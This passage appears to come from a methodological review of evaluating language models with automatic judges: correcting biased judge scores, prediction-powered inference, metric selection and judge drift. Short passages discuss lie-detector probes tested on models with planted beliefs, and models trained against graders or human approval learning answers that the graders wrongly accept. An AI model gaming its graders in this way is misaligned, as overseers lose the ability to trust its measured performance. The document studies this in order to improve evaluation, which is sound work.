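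That failure may have occurred because the model represents its mistakes in a form the probe can't read, or because it learned to write convincing programs without any internal sign of which ones are wrong. In the second case, its programs mislead people but the model is not dishonest. Testing a detector on models with planted beliefs can show that it misses a known kind of lie, but passing the test does not show that it will recognise lies that arise in ordinary training.

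## Choosing among metrics and combining them with human labels

Suppose a researcher has several candidate metrics, human labels she trusts, and the budget to collect a few hundred more labels. The best metric for her depends on whether she will use its scores as they are or correct them with the labels.

### When the more accurate judge gets the order wrong

In a hypothetical example, two LLM judges check 1,000 responses from each of two models for sycophancy. Model A is sycophantic in 200 of its responses and model B in 300.

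| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: false alarms | 60 | 80 |
| Model A: misses | 0 | 60 |
| Model A: measured rate (truly 20%) | 26% | 22% |
| Model B: false alarms | 0 | 70 |
| Model B: misses | 60 | 90 |
| Model B: measured rate (truly 30%) | 24% | 28% |
| Correct labels, both models | 94% | 85% |

Judge 1 is much better at labelling individual responses, but it puts the models in the wrong order because it is too strict with A and too lenient with B. Judge 2 makes more than twice as many mistakes, but at the same rates for both models, so it shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6 but keeps them in the right order.

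*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right on a share *a* of a model's outputs can misstate the model's score by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. It can therefore reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by less than 2(1 − *a*), which is 12 points for Judge 1. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, a judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time on both.

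Reversals are especially likely when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's. A model that gets the same 80 right and 5 more disagrees with the judge only on those 5, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever every model is right on all the questions the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking of ten leading models still changed a great deal when they were graded against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

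*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J:

J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

Here q₁ is the share of sycophantic responses that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. Unlike accuracy or kappa, J does not depend on how common sycophancy is. But Judge 1 also has the higher J, 0.84 against 0.60, when the two models' responses are pooled. Judge 1's bias is visible only when error rates are computed separately for each model.

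### Correcting a rate for known errors

If the researcher knows a judge's error rates, she can recover the true rate from the measured one, as in the first section's example of a truthfulness grader. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Judge 2 flags 70% of sycophantic responses and leaves 90% of the others unflagged. It flagged 22% of model A's responses, so the corrected rate is (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.60, or 20%.

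The correction saves less human labelling than it seems to. If the error rates come from 300 labelled responses, half of them sycophantic, the margin of error on the 20% is about 8 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If people had instead labelled a random 300 of model A's responses and counted the sycophantic ones, the margin would be 4.5 points. But if the error rates hold for every model, the researcher can reuse them to correct the next model's score without new human labels, even if that model is far more or far less sycophantic.

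Reuse fails when the error rates differ between models. Averaged over both models, Judge 1 has a q₁ of 0.88 and a q₀ of 0.96. Correcting both models with these averages gives 26.2% for A and 23.8% for B, so the wrong gap grows from 2 points to 2.4. The formula divides any mismatch by J, so the error is much larger with a weak judge. If J is 0.2, a 5-point mismatch becomes a 25-point error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than guessing. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points:

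| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. The prediction-powered method, explained below, was the only one to identify the better model with any confidence, though it overestimated that model's lead.

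Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. But a shared correction can mislead even when models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the models were practically equal and their J values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for every model, so researchers still have to do much of the labelling that reuse would have saved.

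For rare behaviours, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. It raised 3 false alarms on 94 pairs that people had labelled as different, a rate of 3.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the judge found 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, but could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. In such cases, the formula returns zero or a negative number, however many problems the judge missed.

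Error rates can also vary with the kind of response. A judge that prefers long answers will favour a wordy model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's comparisons alone cannot separate this preference from a real difference in quality, so any automatic adjustment for length relies on an assumption. A few trusted labels can test the assumption, but the test must be repeated for each judge and task. Among the 15 judges in that study, cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers and the most capable did not.

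### Estimating a difference with a biased metric

Prediction-powered inference does not need stable error rates, because it measures the metric's bias on the same models the researcher wants to compare. Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts. People score both answers to L of the prompts, and the metric scores both answers to those L prompts and to U others. For each prompt, let h be the human score for A minus the human score for B, and let m be the same difference in the metric's scores.

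The average of h over the labelled prompts is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, but an imprecise one. The average of m over the unlabelled prompts is precise but biased. Adding the average of h − m over the labelled prompts corrects the bias. A weight λ controls how much the metric counts:

estimate = λ × (average m, unlabelled) + (average of h − λm, labelled)

Rearranging the terms shows why this works:

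estimate = (average h, labelled) + λ × (average m, unlabelled − average m, labelled)

If the researcher chose the labelled prompts at random, the two averages of m are equal in expectation, so the second term is zero on average, however biased the metric is. In any one sample, the term corrects for chance differences between the labelled prompts and the rest. Suppose A leads by 4 points in the human labels, and by 9 points on the metric for the same prompts but only 6 for the rest. The labelled prompts seem to have favoured A more than the others did. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls to 4 + 0.5 × (6 − 9), or 2.5 points.

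The variance of the estimate is

[Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, m) + λ² Var(m)] / L + λ² Var(m) / U

It is smallest when λ = Cov(h, m) / [Var(m) × (1 + L/U)]. Substituting this value gives

variance = Var(h)/L × [1 − r² × U/(L + U)]

where r is the correlation between h and m. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(h)/L, so the metric saves a share of about r² × U/(L + U). With r = 0.6, 200 labelled prompts and 1,800 unlabelled ones, this is 0.36 × 0.9, or 32%. The researcher gets the precision of 296 labelled prompts for the price of 200. If r is zero, so is λ, and she is left with the human estimate.

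This reverses the choice between the two invented judges, making Judge 1 the better one for a researcher who will correct the scores, even though it is the wrong one for ranking these models on raw scores. If the two models' responses are independent, r is about 0.85 for Judge 1 and 0.60 for Judge 2. With the same numbers of prompts, Judge 1 reduces the human labels needed by 65% and Judge 2 by 32%.

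### A saving ratio for choosing metrics

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this to rank metrics. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of r² over all pairs of systems. A metric with a PPSR of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human labels on average, provided unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones.

They tested the method on six data sets from the WMT translation contests of 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. They drew small samples from the human ratings and compared the resulting estimates with the difference over all the ratings. When they used only GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a score, the 95% intervals contained that difference about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings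 alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX did.

Gao and colleagues then compared PPSR with older ways of ranking metrics by counting how many pairs of metrics each could tell apart with statistical significance. These are the totals over the six data sets:

| Method | Pairs told apart (of 2,821) |
|---|---|
| PPSR | 87% |
| Pearson correlation of system averages | 79% |
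| Soft pairwise accuracy | 70% |
| Spearman correlation of system averages | 64% |
| Kendall correlation of system averages | 59% |

PPSR's rankings of metrics also changed least when Gao and colleagues used only some of the translated segments. One reason is that PPSR uses score differences for every segment, while the correlations compare only 11 to 17 averages.

Neither result shows that PPSR ranks metrics correctly, since a ranking by average output length would also be stable. The argument for PPSR is that it directly measures the saving in human labels, and it closely tracked the actual saving when Gao and colleagues resampled the data. It does not show whether a metric is safe to use alone. Judge 1 would get a PPSR of 0.72 despite reversing the order of the models, and because PPSR squares the correlation, even a metric that consistently preferred the worse translation could score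 well.

Their experiments also support having people rate both systems on the same segments, which is usually much more efficient. Using different segments for each system raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set. With few labels, the standard significance test can report nonexistent differences more often than its nominal 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random changes of sign would produce, was more reliable.

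### Why the savings are often small

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used this idea before it had its name. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, they combined crowd workers' ratings with metrics such as ROUGE to evaluate summaries and answers to questions. This reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7 to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric and ratings could guarantee a lower variance, so a better formula would not have increased the saving.

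Part of the problem was the metrics, but noise in the human ratings also limits the saving. If ρ is the metric's correlation with the average rating that many people would give, and γ is the variance of the rating noise divided by the variance in real quality, the saving with plentiful unlabelled data is

saving = ρ² / (1 + γ)

For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.0. At that value, even a perfect metric would reduce the number of human ratings needed by only half, and a metric with a ρ of 0.6 would reduce it by 18%.

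Asking raters to correct the summary instead of scoring it reduced γ to 0.36. For the same precision relative to the spread in quality, the researcher needs about a third fewer ratings, but each costs about $0.40 instead of $0.15, so the total cost rises. The new task also measures a different quantity, how much editing a summary needs. Chaganty and colleagues point out that changing what raters are asked changes the ground truth.

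Dorner and colleagues found that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can save more than half the human labels, however many automatic scores it uses. This limit matters most for new models. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge catches all 50 wrong answers but also flags 50 right ones. The judge is right 95% of the time, but r² is only 0.47. Likewise, if 5% of a model's responses are sycophantic, a judge must be right more than 95% of the time to save over half the labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings above half were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

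### When a metric alone beats a small human sample

When human labels are scarce, a biased metric can identify the better of two systems more often than an unbiased human estimate. Wei and Jia (2021) compared how often metrics and human ratings do this in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. Human ratings are right on average, but a small sample varies a lot by chance. A metric's score hardly varies, which can outweigh its bias. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore was as reliable as about 600 human ratings per system. A researcher who could afford only 100 ratings would have chosen the better system more often by using BERTScore instead.

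The figure of 600 ratings is an average and depends on the task. BERTScore was still wrong on about 9% of the translation pairs, and more text would not have helped. For summaries, the best metrics were wrong on about 29% of pairs. Finding the equivalent figure for a sycophancy judge requires first measuring the judge's bias on similar models. Wei and Jia also assumed that crowd workers' ratings were unbiased, but professional translators overturned the crowd's rankings in the 2020 contest. The figure of 600 is therefore better read as a measure of how well BERTScore predicts a large crowd's ratings.

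### Mistakes in choosing the metric and the sample

All these methods assume that the human labels were not used to design the metric. Suppose a judge overstates model A's lead by 6 points. A researcher rewrites the prompt until the judge overstates the lead by only 1 point on her 200 labelled items, but the error on other items is still 6 points. If she then uses the same 200 labels for the correction with λ at 1, she removes 1 point of bias and leaves 5, so a formula described as unbiased gives a biased estimate.

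Choosing the best of many judges causes a similar error even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose 20 judges are each right 80% of the time and a researcher tests them on the same 100 labels. If their errors are independent, the top scorer will appear to be right about 87% of the time, but on new labels it will be right only about 80% of the time. To avoid both mistakes, the researcher can tune and choose judges on one set of labels and keep the rest for the final correction. This leaves fewer labels for each purpose, which is a reason to compare a few judges instead of dozens.

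Human labels also give a misleading error rate if they cover only the cases a judge is unsure about, even though human judgement seems most useful there. Suppose a judge is confident about 900 of 1,000 responses and wrong on 5% of them, and unsure about the other 100 and wrong on 40%. Its true error rate is 8.5%, but labelling only the unsure cases would give an estimate of 40%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a Rogan–Gladen correction also goes wrong if its error rates come from a convenience sample and the judge's errors cluster in certain kinds of item.

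A researcher can oversample doubtful cases if every response has a known chance of selection and she weights the results accordingly. She could label all 100 doubtful responses and a random 100 of the 900 confident ones, counting each confident response nine times. On average, she would find 40 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, which gives the correct rate of 40 + 9 × 5 = 85 errors in 1,000. If she never samples the confident cases, she cannot find the judge's mistakes among them.

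### What "unbiased" means when the raters are biased

An unbiased estimate equals, on average, the result of having the same kind of raters label every response. It can still be wrong about the models. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 30% of their responses, but model A's sycophancy is subtler, so raters miss 30% of its sycophantic responses and only 10% of model B's. The raters will find rates of 21% and 27%, and both the human-only and the prediction-powered estimates will centre on a 6-point difference even though the true rates are equal. Adding more automatic scores narrows the interval around this false difference but does not correct it.

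A perfect judge would not help, because it would report 30% for both models and the correction would then remove its disagreement with the raters as if it were bias. PPSR would not reveal the problem either, since it can also favour a judge that misses the same things the raters miss.

For truthfulness, a better reference can help. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap score, including crowd workers' labels when experts supply the reference. A researcher who suspects that her raters mistook fluency for truth can therefore treat their labels as one more biased metric, pay specialists to check a random subset with sources and plenty of time, and use the specialists' labels to correct the raters'. If the specialists rarely agree with the crowd, r will be low and the crowd's labels will save little.

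## When a validated metric meets new models, new topics or training pressure

A metric's agreement with people is always measured on a particular set of outputs. Many metrics rely on cues that correlate with the property in that set but may not in new outputs. For example, the length of copied passages was a good guide to consistency in the *SummEval* summaries but would be useless for a model that paraphrases.

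### Accuracy in one context at a time

Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, propose measuring a metric separately in each context, such as the outputs of one system or translations of one quality level. They take each output in the context and damage it, for example by dropping a word or swapping two. A good metric should score the original above the damaged copy:

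local accuracy = pairs in which the original scores higher / all pairs in the context

They average this over all the inputs. An invented example from their paper shows why an overall figure can mislead:

| | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context X | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Context Y | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Context Z | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Overall | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Metrics A and B look equally good overall, but B is safer for someone who doesn't know which context comes next. For someone who works only in context Z, C is the best choice, even though it is the worst metric overall.

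In real data on translation, speech recognition and ranking, every metric's accuracy differed significantly between contexts. The order of the metrics also changed in translation and ranking, but hardly at all in speech recognition. Deviyani and Diaz suggest that the order was more stable in speech recognition because a recording usually has one correct transcript and the metrics all work in similar ways. If they are right, graders that compare a short answer with a single reference should transfer better than sycophancy judges, but they did not test either type of grader.

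Deviyani and Diaz's method needs no human labels, which makes it cheap but limits what it can show. The translation metrics were least accurate on poor translations. Part of the reason may be that dropping a word from a garbled sentence hardly makes it worse, so there is little for a metric to detect. On good translations the test may be too easy, because strong systems rarely leave out words. The result also depends on the kind of damage. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it fails every time the damage consists of swapped words. Deviyani and Diaz therefore applied four randomly chosen kinds of damage to each translation.

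A researcher could test a truthfulness grader by reversing one fact in each of a new model's correct answers. If the grader misses many of the reversals, she knows it is unsuitable before anyone has labelled anything. If it catches them, she still has to find out whether it catches the model's own mistakes.

### Why WebGPT's developers used human raters

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) tested it on TruthfulQA, using GPT-judge to score ordinary GPT-3 models but people to score WebGPT. They explained that GPT-judge closely tracked human labels on GPT-3's answers, while WebGPT's answers were unlike those GPT-judge had learned from.

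Using human raters instead of GPT-judge was a sensible precaution. In its original validation, GPT-judge had graded an unfamiliar model family well but had done poorly on long, qualified or indirect answers, and WebGPT composed its answers from passages it found online. The raters judged 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers true, and 54% both true and informative.

The drawback is that the two sets of scores come from different sources. For the largest GPT-3 model, GPT-judge's score had been within a point of the human score with both prompts used here, so its errors probably matter little. A difference in strictness between WebGPT's raters and the researchers who labelled the original answers could matter more.

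### GPT-judge on altered models

Later researchers used GPT-judge, or a replacement for it, on models whose internal workings they had changed. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true answers from false ones, then push the activity in that direction while the model writes. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) both relied on such a judge for their main results. Both teams say in an appendix that the judge's verdicts are "only sometimes reliable" and that they saw no bias towards any method.

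Wang and colleagues also had ten experts evaluate answers from two models with and without steering, which allows a check of that claim. The figures are percentages of true answers:

| | Judge | Experts | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24.0 | 23.4 | +0.6 |
| LLaMA, steered | 58.0 | 47.9 | +10.1 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | 61.8 | 57.1 | +4.7 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat, steered | 73.3 | 71.1 | +2.2 |

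The judge's score for the original LLaMA almost exactly matched the experts' score, but its score for the steered version was ten points too high. Steering improved LLaMA by 34 points according to the judge and by 24.5 according to the experts. For LLaMA 2-Chat, the judge slightly understated the improvement. Steering clearly helped both models, but checking the judge only on the original LLaMA would not have revealed the ten-point error.

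Wang and colleagues also used a different judge, built on another OpenAI model, because the original GPT-judge had been retired. They warn that their scores therefore differ from those in earlier work. They report 24.0% true answers for LLaMA without steering, while Chen and colleagues report 30.6%. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to make comparisons of steering methods across the two papers unreliable.

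Some of the steered models' gains came from refusals, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. Chen and colleagues raised Llama 2's share of true answers from 40.8% to 74.5%, but the share of informative answers, inferred from their figures, fell from about 92% to 75%. Many of the "corrected" answers in their published examples from Llama 2-Chat are "I have no comment".

In one category, the same appendix lists three answers as turning incorrect after steering, but two of them are word for word the same as the answers before steering. Either the judge gave the same text two different labels or the researchers sorted the examples wrongly.

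### Two reuses of ELEPHANT

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models become more sycophantic when they know the user. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models each student's conversations, or a short personality profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. They used GPT-4o, with a prompt from the first version of ELEPHANT, to judge whether each response suggested that the user had done something wrong, and counted the response as sycophantic if it did not.

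They revalidated the judge on 300 new responses, each labelled by three of the researchers. The judge matched the majority label on 81.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.63, while pairs of human annotators agreed on 75.2%. In the original validation of this prompt, the judge's figures were 83% and 0.67. The drop in kappa is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.09 with 300 responses, so the judge seems to have transferred well to newer models and shorter responses.

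The check is weakest for personality profiles, which produced the largest increases for three of the models, including an estimated 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the appendix, half of the 300 responses came from models with no context and half from models with the students' conversations, so none came from models with a profile.

Pooled agreement also cannot show whether the judge makes the same mistakes in each condition. Suppose a model criticises the user in 60% of its responses with or without a profile, but more gently when it has one. If the judge misses 10% of the blunt criticisms and 30% of the gentle ones, and makes no other mistakes, the measured rate of sycophancy rises from 46% to 58% even though the model criticises the user just as often. To explain Gemini's 45-point increase in this way, the judge would have to miss about two thirds of the criticisms, which seems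 unlikely. But several of the other increases were below 20 points, and this kind of error could more easily explain those.

The conflicts had also changed. Jain and colleagues took them from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, then had ChatGPT shorten them and remove personal details. In one shortened version, the user asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend's guests stay until seven. A model that answers "no" may be giving good advice, even if the forum had good reason to blame the original writer. So the label "sycophantic" can be wrong even when the judge correctly identifies what the response suggests.

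Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, kept ELEPHANT's rubric but replaced its judge. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash for relationship advice, using 300 problems in eight phrasings each, and followed every response with "Are you sure?". The researchers scored the responses by hand and compared the results with those of three LLM judges. They then chose the judge that came closest for each behaviour: Gemini 3 Flash for validation and indirectness, and Claude 3 Haiku for framing. These are the average rates for GPT-5 Mini over the eight phrasings, calculated from the published scores:

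| | People: first reply → follow-up | Chosen judge: first reply → follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 55% → 39% | 56% → 26% |
| Indirectness | 68% → 54% | 21% → 45% |
| Framing | 69% → 81% | 67% → 63% |

For two of the three behaviours, the chosen judge got the direction of the change wrong. Human raters found GPT-5 Mini less indirect in its follow-ups for all eight phrasings, but the judge scored it as more indirect for all eight. Anyone who used the judge to study the effect of a follow-up question would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the raters. Choi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that automatic scoring of indirectness becomes more reliable in follow-ups, where the judge's average is closer to the human average.

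The judge also missed most of the difference between the two models. In first replies, people found GPT-5 Mini indirect 72% of the time and Gemini 31%, while the judge put them at 22% and 20%. (These averages leave out one phrasing, because the published tables disagree about the judge's score for it.)

A rubric that worked well with one judge worked less well with others. The replies were limited to 100 tokens and covered a single topic, so we cannot tell how much of the failure came from the new judges and how much from the new kind of response. For framing, even the best judge matched people only on average in the first replies, and averages can match despite many mistakes if the mistakes cancel out.

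### What happens when a model is selected by its grader

A metric can also fail because somebody uses it to improve the model. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the invented grader from the first section accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The model writes independent drafts until the grader accepts one. Of every 100 drafts, the grader accepts 54 correct ones and 12 incorrect ones, so 54/66, or about 82%, of the published answers are correct.

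| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score for the model | 66% | 100% |
| Truly correct | 60% | 82% |
| Incorrect answers that the grader catches | 70% | 0% |
| Agreement with a perfect human rater | 82% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0 |

Selection improved the model, but the grader now overstates the model's accuracy by 18 points instead of 6. The grader can no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because it missed every mistake that remains. Rechecking only raw agreement would not reveal these problems.

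Training a model against a grader can do more damage than using the grader to select answers. Selection only picks from answers the original model might have written, whereas training can teach the model to write new kinds of answers that the grader wrongly accepts. The model's score can then rise while its true accuracy stays the same or falls. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when the score was human approval.

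Translation researchers encountered this problem early. In the 2005 NIST evaluation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Tuning to BLEU may partly explain the difference, but that entry was also unlike the others because people had edited it. The same problem arises today when a system generates many translations, keeps the one that a learned metric such as MetricX scores highest, and is then evaluated with MetricX. Evaluating it with a different metric is better but doesn't fully solve the problem, because translation metrics share many of their mistakes.

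Nakano and colleagues avoided this circularity by having people judge the results. They trained a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and their best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred the selected answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, so selection had produced a real improvement. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. This keeps the outputs closer to those on which the reward model was accurate, but limits how much they can improve.

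The steering methods introduced a weaker form of the same circularity. Researchers derived the steering directions from TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers, and GPT-judge was also trained on reference answers to these questions. Steering could therefore push a model towards answers with features that raise the judge's score, whether or not the answers are true. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best settings. If they ranked the settings by the judge's scores, the search would have favoured those whose answers the judge overrated. Either effect could have contributed to the ten-point error on steered LLaMA.

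### Judges and their own model family

A judge may also favour answers written by itself or by related models, perhaps because their style is familiar. High scores for its own family are not enough to show this, because those answers may really be better. The test needs human labels for both groups:

family bias = (judge − human score, own family) − (judge − human score, other models)

The judge favours its own family if the result is positive on a metric where a high score is good, or negative on one where a low score is good, such as sycophancy.

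Choi and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini, as a judge, agreed with people more closely on its own responses than on Gemini's. They interpret this as a preference for itself, but it shows only that the judge was more accurate on its own responses. The judge might have been too harsh on Gemini's responses, which would support their interpretation, or too lenient, which would contradict it.

Their published scores allow the calculation for Gemini as a judge, and they show the opposite of self-preference. In first replies, Gemini understated GPT-5 Mini's indirectness by about 50 points and its own by 11. It overstated framing sycophancy by 31 points in its own responses and 24 in GPT-5 Mini's. Using Gemini's scores to compare the two models would therefore have biased the comparison against Gemini.

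Using a judge from a third model family removes the direct conflict of interest, but the judge can still be biased towards one of the models. Claude 3 Haiku labelled nearly all of both models' first replies as indirect, so its labels obscured the difference between the models, as Gemini's did.

### When to collect new human labels

Deviyani and Diaz advise rechecking metrics regularly as a model develops. The failures above suggest which changes call for a new human sample and what to compare in it:

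| What changed | Outputs to label | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | Its outputs and those of a model already checked | Different rates of false alarms and misses |
| Longer answers, follow-up questions or stored memories | Outputs with and without the change | Whether the judge and people find a change in the same direction |
| A new topic or language | Outputs on old and new topics | Whether raters still agree, and whether the rubric still fits |
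| A new judge or judge prompt | Outputs that people have already labelled, then some new ones | Different scores for the same text |
| Training, steering or selection | Outputs from before and after | Whether the judge's score rises more than the human score |

The labelled sample should contain enough outputs from each group the researcher wants to compare. Jain and colleagues would have needed labels for responses written with personality profiles, and a few hundred more labels from the other conditions would not have been a substitute. If the judge rarely flags anything, the researcher can oversample flagged outputs within each group and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

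The most useful single number is the difference in bias, calculated like the family bias above. For LLaMA it is 10.1 − 0.6, or 9.5 points. If the judge and the raters disagree on a share d of the outputs, and the researcher draws n outputs at random from each of two groups, the margin of error on this difference is at most about

1.96 × √(2d/n)

If the metric and the human labels disagree on 18% of items, 30 labels per group give a margin of error of 21 points on the difference in bias between groups, which is enough to detect only a very large difference. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 140 labels per group, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 560. If the bias clearly differs between the groups, the researcher cannot compare them using raw scores, but can use the new labels to make a prediction-powered estimate instead.

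Raters' standards can change between rounds, which can look like a change in the judge. Having new raters relabel some outputs from an earlier round shows whether they are stricter than the old raters. If the model has been trained on human approval, the new raters also need more time or better evidence than the people who supplied that approval. Otherwise, answers that fooled people during training will probably fool the new raters too.
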